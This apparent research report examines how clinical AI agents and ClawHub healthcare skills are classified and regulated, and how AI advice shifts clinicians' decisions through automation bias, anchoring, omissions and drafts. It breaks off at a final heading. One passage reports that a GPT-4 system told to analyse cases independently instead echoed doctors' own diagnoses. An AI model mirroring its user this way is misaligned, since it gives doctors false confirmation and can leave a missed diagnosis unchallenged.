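FDA commissioner Makary said that the January guidance documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The agency issued them without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. On 7 January it also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

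Supporters of lighter rules argue that clinicians judge the software's advice before it affects a patient, as they already do with information from textbooks and colleagues. They also argue that regulating every reference tool as a device would make useful products slower and more expensive to develop. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the US Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and had held back new products.

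Cooley objects in particular to the FDA's use of automation bias. The firm notes that physicians routinely make urgent decisions and that the only support the agency cites is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That paper is thin evidence for a rule covering modern medicine, but its weakness doesn't show that clinicians review automated advice well. More recent experiments have tested clinicians on this directly.

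Critics of light regulation doubt that review by a clinician offers enough protection. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) warns that clinicians may gradually come to rely too much on AI while the work of checking it grows. It is a viewpoint article, so it doesn't measure either effect. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 health professionals in Germany, who also expected agents to bring extra monitoring and checking. If clinicians have no time set aside for that work, they may skip it.

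The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, makes a related complaint in *Medizinprodukte*, warning that fewer independent checks under the EU reform would leave safety gaps. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, and COCIR's members have an interest in avoiding them.

COCIR's own proposal would put review by a clinician at the centre of the law. It would drop the distinction between informing and driving, and classify software by the patient's situation and whether a health professional oversees the output:

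| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR argues, reasonably, that oversight is easier to verify than the difference between informing and driving. An inspector can ask whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts, and whether that person can reject it. The proposal would also handle patient-facing software sensibly, since it would put a chest-pain adviser that spoke directly to patients in class III.

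However, the same adviser would fall to class IIa if a nurse were on the phone. That is a large reduction, given that the nurse may have a queue of callers and only the agent's questions to rely on. COCIR says that inspectors can ask whether oversight is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal", but its proposed legal text doesn't require meaningful oversight. A developer could get the lower class by stating that a professional will oversee the output, without showing that professionals catch the agent's mistakes.

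The case for light regulation is much stronger when the decision can wait and the clinician can see the evidence. For example, a doctor choosing a long-term cholesterol drug can read the guideline before prescribing. The FDA's test at least separates such cases from urgent ones, while COCIR's would treat a professional's involvement as lowering the risk equally in both.

### Declared purpose and potential harm

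All these official classes depend on a system's *intended use*, meaning the purpose, users and patients its developer says it is for. IMDRF takes this from the developer's specifications, instructions and other product information. A developer could describe the chest-pain adviser as a tool that lists possible causes and relevant guidelines for a nurse to consider. If regulators accepted that it only informs clinical management, it would drop from IMDRF category III to II, even if nurses kept using it to decide who needed an ambulance.

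COCIR warns that the Commission's draft would let makers choose the word "informing" to stay in a lower class. But COCIR's own rule would depend on how the developer intends professionals to use the output, so it has the same weakness.

Classifying software by its intended use can also miss some systems entirely. A general-purpose chatbot with no declared medical purpose falls outside IMDRF's definition of a medical device, even if many people ask it about chest pain. An agent's use can also change after release. If a clinic loads its own triage skill into an office assistant, the assistant starts giving medical advice that its developer may never have planned for. Yang and colleagues argue that AI that keeps changing is straining approval systems built around a defined use and limited functions.

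Even an accurate description of an agent's use only establishes how much harm a wrong output could do, not how often the agent is wrong or how often people act on its mistakes. The 2014 framework states that patient safety depends on how much users rely on the output and whether they can spot errors, but it bases the category only on the significance of the information and the patient's situation.

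IMDRF acknowledged in 2025 that experts had no broadly accepted method for estimating how likely software is to fail. It suggested that assessors could assume the software will fail, setting the probability of failure to 1, and then estimate the risk from other factors. It also recommended assigning a category before taking safety controls into account. This approach is sensible before a product's release, when nobody has seen the product used on many patients and regulators need to decide how closely to examine it.

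The resulting category is much less useful to a hospital choosing between two products. Two advisers with the same intended use would be in the same category even if one gave dangerous advice on one call in a thousand and the other on one call in five. Two identical advisers in different clinics would also share a category, even if only one clinic had staff who caught the mistakes.

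## How often do technical scores and clinical impact disagree?

No one seems to have published a count of how often technical scores and clinical impact disagree. The closest evidence is a study by Xu and colleagues, who classified 557 public healthcare skills by technical risk, autonomy and clinical impact. They conclude that general technical risk "does not reliably capture clinical risk". Their figures support this for autonomy and for the highest level of technical risk, but are much weaker evidence about tool access. At least 30 of the skills, and possibly as many as 280, have read-only labels but still influence or drive health decisions.

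### The 557 skills

Xu and colleagues began with the 58,159 skills listed on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to select skills whose names and descriptions were mainly about clinical care, medical operations or the life sciences as used in care. They instructed it to exclude fitness and wellness skills with no clinical purpose, as well as any doubtful cases. Removing duplicates left 557 skills, about 1% of the marketplace.

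Another model, GPT-5.4, then labeled each skill based on its main instruction file. The researchers had developed the categories by reviewing an initial sample by hand. Clinical impact has four classes: a skill's output has no bearing on health decisions, informs them, influences them, or drives them.

Most of the skills are short sets of instructions, with a median length of 647 tokens. A third automate workflows, 30% do health education, 27% monitor patients and 22% support diagnosis (one skill can do several of these). The most common inputs are forms and typed conversation, and only nine skills work mainly from medical images. Many of the skills therefore resemble the chest-pain adviser, at least in that someone types in information and gets text back.

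Patients and other consumers are the largest group of intended users (37.1%), followed by researchers (22.4%), clinicians (20.3%) and hospital administrators (12.1%). Many of these skills may therefore be used without a clinician to catch mistakes.

Healthcare skills look fairly low-risk on technical measures alone. Using the four levels from Ling and colleagues, the model rated 177 skills safe, 103 a privacy risk, 269 a moderate risk and 8 (1.4%) a critical risk. The critical share was 9% on the general marketplace that Ling and colleagues studied. A different model rated those skills, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a lower share in healthcare is unsurprising because few healthcare skills need to move money or run arbitrary commands.

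The clinical impact ratings differ from the technical scores. The model classified 56 skills as driving health decisions, 251 as influencing them, 66 as informing them and 184 as having no bearing on them. The 307 skills classified as influencing or driving decisions make up 55% of the total.

### Clinical impact by autonomy level

Xu and colleagues published a full comparison of clinical impact with autonomy. Their autonomy scale measures how much control the user keeps, from L1, a passive tool that retrieves information, to L5, an agent that acts in the real world without asking. These levels are unrelated to the L0–L3 levels of technical risk. At L3, a skill completes a limited digital task that the user hands over, such as writing a summary or an assessment.

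| Clinical impact | L1, passive tool | L2, active assistant | L3, delegated executor | L4, supervised actor | L5, autonomous agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives decisions | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 56 |
| Influences decisions | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 | 251 |
| Informs decisions | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 | 66 |
| No clinical impact | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 | 184 |
| Total | 38 | 167 | 244 | 107 | 1 | 557 |
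| Share that influences or drives | 5% | 62% | 53% | 66% | One skill | 55% |

The shares in the bottom row jump after L1, then fall and rise again. They would rise steadily if autonomy were a good stand-in for clinical impact. Autonomy separates the passive tools from the rest, but it does little to distinguish the rest by clinical impact.

Knowing a skill's autonomy level also improves prediction only slightly. Guessing that every skill influences or drives decisions would be right 55% of the time, and guessing "no" for L1 skills and "yes" for the rest would raise that to 61%. Part of this gain may come from the definitions, because a model will tend to label a skill that only looks things up both as a passive tool and as informing decisions.

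According to the paper's text, L3 is the most common level in every row. In the table, however, more of the skills that drive decisions are at L2 (23 assistants that work under the user's control) than at L3 (20 delegated executors). The difference is small, but it concerns the skills with the strongest influence. A hospital that reviewed only skills at L4 and L5 would miss 43 of the 56 skills that drive decisions.

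Autonomy still matters. The only L5 skill is an emergency guardian designed for users who may be unable to respond. With permission given in advance, it can make recordings, broadcast the user's location, alert contacts and call the emergency services. A wrong judgement takes effect at once. Xu and colleagues consider skills that combine high clinical impact with substantial delegated action the clearest concern for governance, even though they are rare.

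### How many read-only skills affect decisions?

The paper's main claim about tool access is that "many skills with limited tool access still influence clinical judgment". Checking this would take a table of technical risk against clinical impact, like the one the paper has for autonomy. The paper gives only separate totals for each technical level and each impact class, so readers can't tell how many skills are, for example, both technically safe and clinically influential.

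They do set limits, however. Of the 557 skills, 307 influence or drive decisions. Another count gives 280 that are read-only, because the rubric defines both safe and privacy-risk skills as read-only (177 + 103). The two counts add up to 587, which is 30 more than the number of skills, so at least 30 skills must be in both groups. In general, if *a* skills have one property and *b* have another, then the smallest possible overlap is:

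a + b − 557

If the result is negative, the smallest overlap is zero. The largest possible overlap is whichever of *a* and *b* is smaller.

| Technical level | Skills at that level | Fewest that could influence or drive decisions | Most that could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 177 | 0 | 177 |
| Safe or privacy risk (read-only) | 280 | 30 | 280 |
| Safe or moderate risk | 446 | 196 | 307 |
| Anything below critical | 549 | 299 | 307 |

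The last row is the strongest result against technical scores. Only eight skills are rated critical. Even if all eight drive decisions, a hospital that reviewed only those would still miss 299 of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions, including 48 of the 56 that drive them.

Xu and colleagues argue that a skill rated technically safe or moderate can still have clinical implications, and at least 196 such skills influence or drive decisions. But the moderate level is for skills that can write, edit or send something. A skill that changes a patient's medication list might well be rated moderate, even though its tool access isn't limited. The figure therefore shows that a moderate rating is a poor guide to clinical impact, but not that read-only skills often affect decisions.

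The published totals imply at least 30 disagreements among read-only skills, or about one in nine of those skills. The minimum rises to 96 if skills that merely inform decisions also count. For skills rated safe, the minimum is zero, because the totals would still add up if none of the 177 influenced a decision, although that seems unlikely.

A hospital could also use tool access as a test, treating every skill that can change something as clinically important and every read-only skill as unimportant. In the best case, all 277 skills that can change something (those rated moderate or critical) influence or drive decisions, and only 30 of the 280 read-only skills do. The test would then misclassify 30 skills, or 5% of the total. In the worst case, all 280 read-only skills influence or drive decisions, but only 27 of the others do. The test would then misclassify 530 skills, or 95%.

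Both extremes are implausible. If technical risk and clinical impact were unrelated, about 154 of the read-only skills would influence or drive decisions. That figure is a reference point rather than an estimate, because the two could easily be related. For example, a skill that records a patient's blood pressure and warns about high readings both writes data and influences decisions. Skills like that would make tool access a better guide to clinical impact, but skills that interpret a lab result without saving anything would make it a worse one.

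The study establishes that one marketplace has at least a few dozen read-only skills with clinical influence. Whether there are "many" depends on a number the paper doesn't report.

The same arithmetic gives a more useful minimum for warnings. Only 163 of the 557 skills include a disclaimer or a statement of their scope. Even if all 163 were among the skills that influence or drive decisions, 144 of those decision-related skills, nearly half, would still have no stated boundary. An agent could load one of them for a patient or a situation that its author never considered, with no instruction to hold back.

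*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for medical research skills that automatically rejects most types of skill if a required medical disclaimer is missing. However, a disclaimer does not correct wrong advice, and Xu and colleagues note that existing disclaimers often leave the user responsible for checking the output.

Filling in the missing table shouldn't be difficult. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no later version of the study and no public release of its labels, but the skills are in a public archive. Hu and colleagues have also released their ClawHub dataset, including text files and security signals. Researchers would need to pick out the healthcare skills and label them again for technical risk and clinical impact. Most healthcare skills are only a page or two long, so clinicians could read a good sample of them without using a model.

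### How reliable are the labels?

The limits above take every label as correct, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Xu and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-5.4's labels with human judgements. This is surprising because several of the same researchers had recently worked on a survey of healthcare agents, also by Xu and colleagues, which recommends that any paper using a language model as a judge report how well the model agrees with clinicians. They also had a second person review every label in that survey.

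The minimum of 30 is sensitive to small classification errors. Of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions, 251 are in the "influences" class, and the paper doesn't define the boundary between informing a decision and influencing it. If GPT-5.4 put 30 of those 251 skills (12%) one class too high, the total would fall to 277 and the smallest possible overlap with the read-only skills would be zero. That is not a high error rate for a judgement this vague.

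Human experts might not quickly settle whether a technical score reflects clinical impact. Hou and colleagues had two experts rate 75 medical research skills for quality and readiness for release. Agreement between the experts' scores was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. They chose the same release category, out of four, for 28 of the 75 skills. The automated audit agreed somewhat more closely with the experts' combined scores, at 0.45, but matched their release category for only 22 skills.

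The experts had no practice session to set common standards, which probably lowered their agreement. They also judged overall quality, a broader question than whether a skill influences health decisions. Still, their results show that one unchecked set of labels is weak evidence, whether it comes from a model or a single expert.

Technical ratings also vary between raters. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected security reports for more than 83,000 ClawHub skills. Nvidia's scanner reported at least one problem of high severity or worse in 50.4% of them, while Tencent's scanner did so in 28.0%. Neither scanner uses Ling and colleagues' levels, so these rates can't replace the figure of 1.4% for healthcare skills rated critical.

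If a stricter rater put 28% of the healthcare skills in the top technical level, a hospital that reviewed only that level would miss at least 151 of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions. If the rater put 50.4% there, the hospital would miss at least 26, but it would have to review about half of the healthcare skills. The finding that a top-level filter misses almost all of the 307 skills therefore depends on a rater who puts very few skills in that level.

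The labels also describe what a skill's author wrote in the instruction file, which may differ from what the skill does. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared the abilities that 49,943 skills declare in their descriptions with those in their code and instructions. They found at least one mismatch in 80% of the skills. More than half of the mismatches were abilities that the description left out. They attribute 81% of the mismatches they classified to oversights by developers and the rest to bad intent.

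GPT-5.4 read the full instructions, not just the description, so it may have noticed many of these abilities. But it didn't read the separate scripts that come with some skills. A read-only label would understate a skill's tool access if one of those scripts changes files.

A label on a skill does not limit the agent that loads it. Skills can include a field that lists permissions, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that this field restricts nothing, so a skill can access far more than it lists. Suppose a hospital gives an agent permission to place drug orders and then adds a skill with dosing rules. The skill might contain only text and get a safe rating, but the agent could still use those rules to place a wrong order.

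The sample is limited to one marketplace, ClawHub, on one day. ClawHub has since grown a great deal, and the scanner study found 85,130 skills there. Public skills may differ from the software that hospitals buy or build. Xu and colleagues suggest that the public marketplace favours consumer uses because developers can package them without connecting to clinical systems. Skills that need such a connection, such as those that place orders, may be more common inside hospitals, and tool access would matter more for them.

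A few prolific developers also strongly affect the results. The 557 skills have 233 authors, but five of them wrote a third of the skills, and one wrote 80. That one person could have written all 30 of the guaranteed read-only skills that influence or drive decisions. If the author used the same template each time, all 30 would reflect a single design decision.

These skills also seem to have few users. The most popular healthcare skill had 230 installs, compared with 6,100 for the most popular skill on ClawHub. Low numbers are normal on the platform, and Hu and colleagues found that most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads. The percentages therefore describe what developers publish and are weak evidence of how many patients are exposed to these skills. One triage agent on a busy hospital phone line could affect more people than all 557 skills together.

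Even a complete table with perfect labels would compare technical scores only with a skill's potential influence, which is one part of clinical risk.

### Three agents rated on both scales

Rating three invented agents shows how the disagreements arise. The agents are the chest-pain adviser, the scheduling agent, and one that places drug orders in the hospital's system without waiting for a doctor's approval. The technical levels below come from the rubric by Ling and colleagues, and the R tiers from the healthcare survey by Xu and colleagues.

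| Agent | Technical level | R tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chest-pain adviser | Safe | R3, direct or time-critical |
| Scheduling agent | Moderate risk | R0, administrative |
| Order-placing agent | Moderate risk | R3, direct or time-critical |

The adviser changes nothing and reads no private data, so it is rated safe on the technical rubric, but it falls in the top R tier because a possible heart attack is urgent.

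The scheduling agent is a moderate technical risk because it can change the calendar, but it is in the lowest R tier. Xu and colleagues describe the main risks of administrative agents as "operational and legal rather than clinical". The two scales therefore rank the adviser and the scheduling agent in opposite orders.

The order-placing agent is harder to rate. It changes something, so it is at least a moderate risk. The critical level doesn't list drug orders among its operations, and a doctor can usually cancel an order before anybody gives the drug. Read literally, the rubric gives an agent that can order a fatal dose the same technical rating as one that books appointments. An auditor who followed the rubric's worst-case rule might choose critical instead, because giving a drug can't be undone. That would be the sensible choice, but another auditor could reasonably disagree.

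The R tiers put the order-placing agent far from the scheduling agent but level with the adviser. The technical rubric is useful here because it separates an agent that can change something from one that only gives advice.

At least 30 skills in the ClawHub data must resemble the adviser, in that they are read-only but influence or drive decisions. The data don't establish a minimum number of skills like the scheduling agent, which can change things but have no clinical impact. Such skills almost certainly exist, though, because 29 of the skills with no clinical impact are supervised actors at L4.

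A low clinical rating can also be wrong. According to Xu and colleagues, an agent's tier should reflect the highest plausible harm in its intended workflow. If the scheduling agent deletes a cancer follow-up and nobody notices, the patient's treatment could start months late. By that rule, the agent arguably belongs above R0, even though its work is administrative. The technical rubric would handle this case better, because the agent's rating would rise to critical if the hospital couldn't restore deleted appointments. Somebody would then probably check what the agent was allowed to delete.

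## How can an agent that only advises change a clinician's decision?

An agent that only gives advice can change a clinician's decision in four main ways. The clinician may accept a wrong answer, stay too close to the agent's first suggestion, stop looking for a problem because the agent didn't raise one, or work from a summary or draft that leaves something out. Good advice can affect patients in the same ways, and in several trials it made doctors much more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and image-reading software rather than agents that work through a task in several steps, but in each case a clinician decides what to do with the output.

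### Accepting a wrong answer

Clinicians accepted wrong automated advice long before they had language models. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print their own interpretation of the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The software couldn't prescribe anything, but clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

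*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its suggestions were wrong.

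Experience gave more protection against AI errors in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

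Training doctors to question AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. Half had access to the original advice, and the other half had access to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

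Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because they include three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

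An agent's *adoption rate* is the share of its wrong outputs that people act on. A high rate doesn't always mean that the agent strongly influenced them, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated adoption from influence in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions that the doctors couldn't see.

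When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions made the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway. On these estimates, seeing the suggestion accounts for at most about 17 percentage points, and this difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

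Doctors using the same assistant included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The benefit might be smaller than this suggests, because doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer.

### Staying close to the first suggestion

Advice can shift a clinician's judgement even if the clinician doesn't accept it outright. This is called anchoring. When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure the shift with the *weight of advice*:

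weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, the software suggests 30%, and the doctor settles on 20%. The weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor had adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. In a study of family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk, the average was 54%.

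Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and the AI's influence grew when they had to hurry.

The experts' accuracy improved overall, but they also dropped a correct estimate in favour of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6–11% in earlier research on other specialties. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Giving the AI's estimate half the weight is often sensible, since two independent estimates can correct each other, but it becomes a problem when the AI is badly wrong and the expert can't tell.

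One obvious remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

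Seeing the AI's suggestions first did no harm on average. Doctors who saw them first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would directly affect care. The AI scored close to 90% alone, so staying near its suggestions was usually safe. Answering first might be better with a less accurate system.

Having doctors answer first also had an unintended drawback. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any answers. A doctor who had overlooked a heart attack might therefore ask the AI for a second opinion and get a list that also omits it.

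### Stopping the search when the agent flags nothing

An agent can also mislead a clinician through an error of omission. If the chest-pain adviser never asks whether the pain spreads to the caller's jaw, the nurse may not ask either. Such errors are harder to notice than a wrong recommendation because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *Black Box Warning* quotes researchers who studied automation in aviation and concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

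Radiology provides some evidence that AI advice can change clinicians' decisions. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer, although the studies showing harm were small or not randomised. The much larger Swedish MASAI trial is more reassuring. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

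In the MASAI trial, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI support, compared with 1.76 with standard reading. There was therefore no sign that radiologists stopped searching carefully when the AI found nothing, which should have led to more of these cancers. But MASAI tested specialised software in an organised screening programme for a single disease. A general adviser has to cover thousands of conditions, and its user may not know which ones it failed to consider.

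Long use of AI might also weaken a clinician's ability to search without it. In a trial of colonoscopy, software that highlighted suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using it routinely. Sánchez treats that result as preliminary because it comes from one before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed in the meantime.

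### Working from a draft or summary

A summary determines which facts a busy clinician sees first. If an agent summarises a long record and leaves out a blood thinner, the clinician could prescribe a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. Every statement in the summary might be true, and the clinician would have to open the full record to find the omission. An agent's draft similarly influences what the clinician writes, because keeping a sentence is easier than questioning it.

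In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them, according to a summary by Epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the faults included factual errors and harmful omissions, and that doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe to use, and 80% agreed that they made the work less demanding.

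Clinicians seem to treat drafts more sceptically in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work.

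These findings don't necessarily contradict the simulation. A doctor can make a draft shorter or friendlier and still miss a wrong dose. The pilots show that doctors change drafts, which is easy to count from message records. Someone would have to check each draft against the patient's chart to find out whether doctors fix the dangerous parts.

### Why clinicians don't check more, and what explanations do

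To check an agent's diagnosis properly, a doctor has to return to the patient's symptoms, history and test results and consider what else could explain them. This is most of the work of making a diagnosis, so it uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The US exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can review does not give them time for thorough checking.

Explanations could make an agent's advice easier to check, but a fluent explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual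 explanations of the AI's output didn't prevent this.

AI can also make clinicians more confident without changing their conclusion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Added confidence is worrying if the first judgement was wrong, because a more confident doctor is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

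The format of an explanation may matter a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place instead of planting errors.

| Advice the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
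|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | +2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right as well as its diagnosis. The result for ranked lists is surprising, because doctors write such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list with several plausible entries makes the first one look carefully chosen. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist specific claims to check against the scan, which could make mistakes easier to spot.

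The figures on wrong diagnoses are based on very few mistakes, though. GPT-4 was wrong on five cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so the groups didn't see the same set of errors. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may also have come from more accurate diagnoses from GPT-4. The advantage remained after one adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but was no longer statistically significant when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

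### When advice improves the decision

Advice that is usually right mostly improves clinicians' decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult written cases of kidney disease. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5.

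The larger problem in this trial was good advice that doctors didn't use. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 wrong. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, well above the doctors it was helping.

Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. That is a much better result than in the experiments with planted errors, but the 69 appear to be all of the group's initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. That would mean the doctors had fewer than 69 chances to be misled. The trial also doesn't show how doctors would do with an AI that was wrong more often. The comparison group had no other reference sources, which may have made the AI look more useful than it would be in a hospital.

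Doctors can fail to benefit from an accurate system if they give its output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average performance because they underweighted its output, which the researchers called "automation neglect" (*Third annual transplant AI symposium*). This is the opposite of automation bias, but one department could have both problems if its doctors ignored the AI when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

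How doctors use the AI seems to affect how much it helps them. In an earlier trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors ordinary access to GPT-4. These doctors scored 76%, barely higher than the 74% scored by doctors using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but with a system that compared its reasoning with the doctor's, and found a clear gain. More of Everett's participants had used language models before, so the system's design may not explain the whole difference.

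Training may help doctors benefit from AI even if it doesn't protect them from its mistakes. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in 2026, in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country took a course on AI. Those who then used a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one.

Even a system that helps on average can make some decisions worse. When doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. To judge whether the system was worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how serious those 12 changes were, because one missed heart attack could outweigh several small improvements to a treatment plan.

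### What planted errors can't show

Experiments with planted errors are a good way to test whether wrong advice can change a decision, because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong and can compare doctors who saw them with doctors who didn't. But these experiments can't show how often an agent gives wrong advice in practice, because the researchers choose how many errors to plant. In the trial with the altered ChatGPT advice, they planted an error in half of the cases.

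Planting errors in an experiment could affect how doctors behave. A doctor who keeps noticing mistakes may start checking everything, while one whose agent has been right for months may stop checking. Doctors in a hospital could therefore adopt an agent's advice more or less often than doctors in an experiment. Planted errors might also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Written cases can't measure harm to patients. After a wrong decision in real care, a pharmacist might query the prescription, a test might rule out the diagnosis, or the patient might come back the next day. But doctors at work are often tired and interrupted. They also have to gather the facts that a written case provides, and an agent's early suggestion could influence which questions they ask.

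### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

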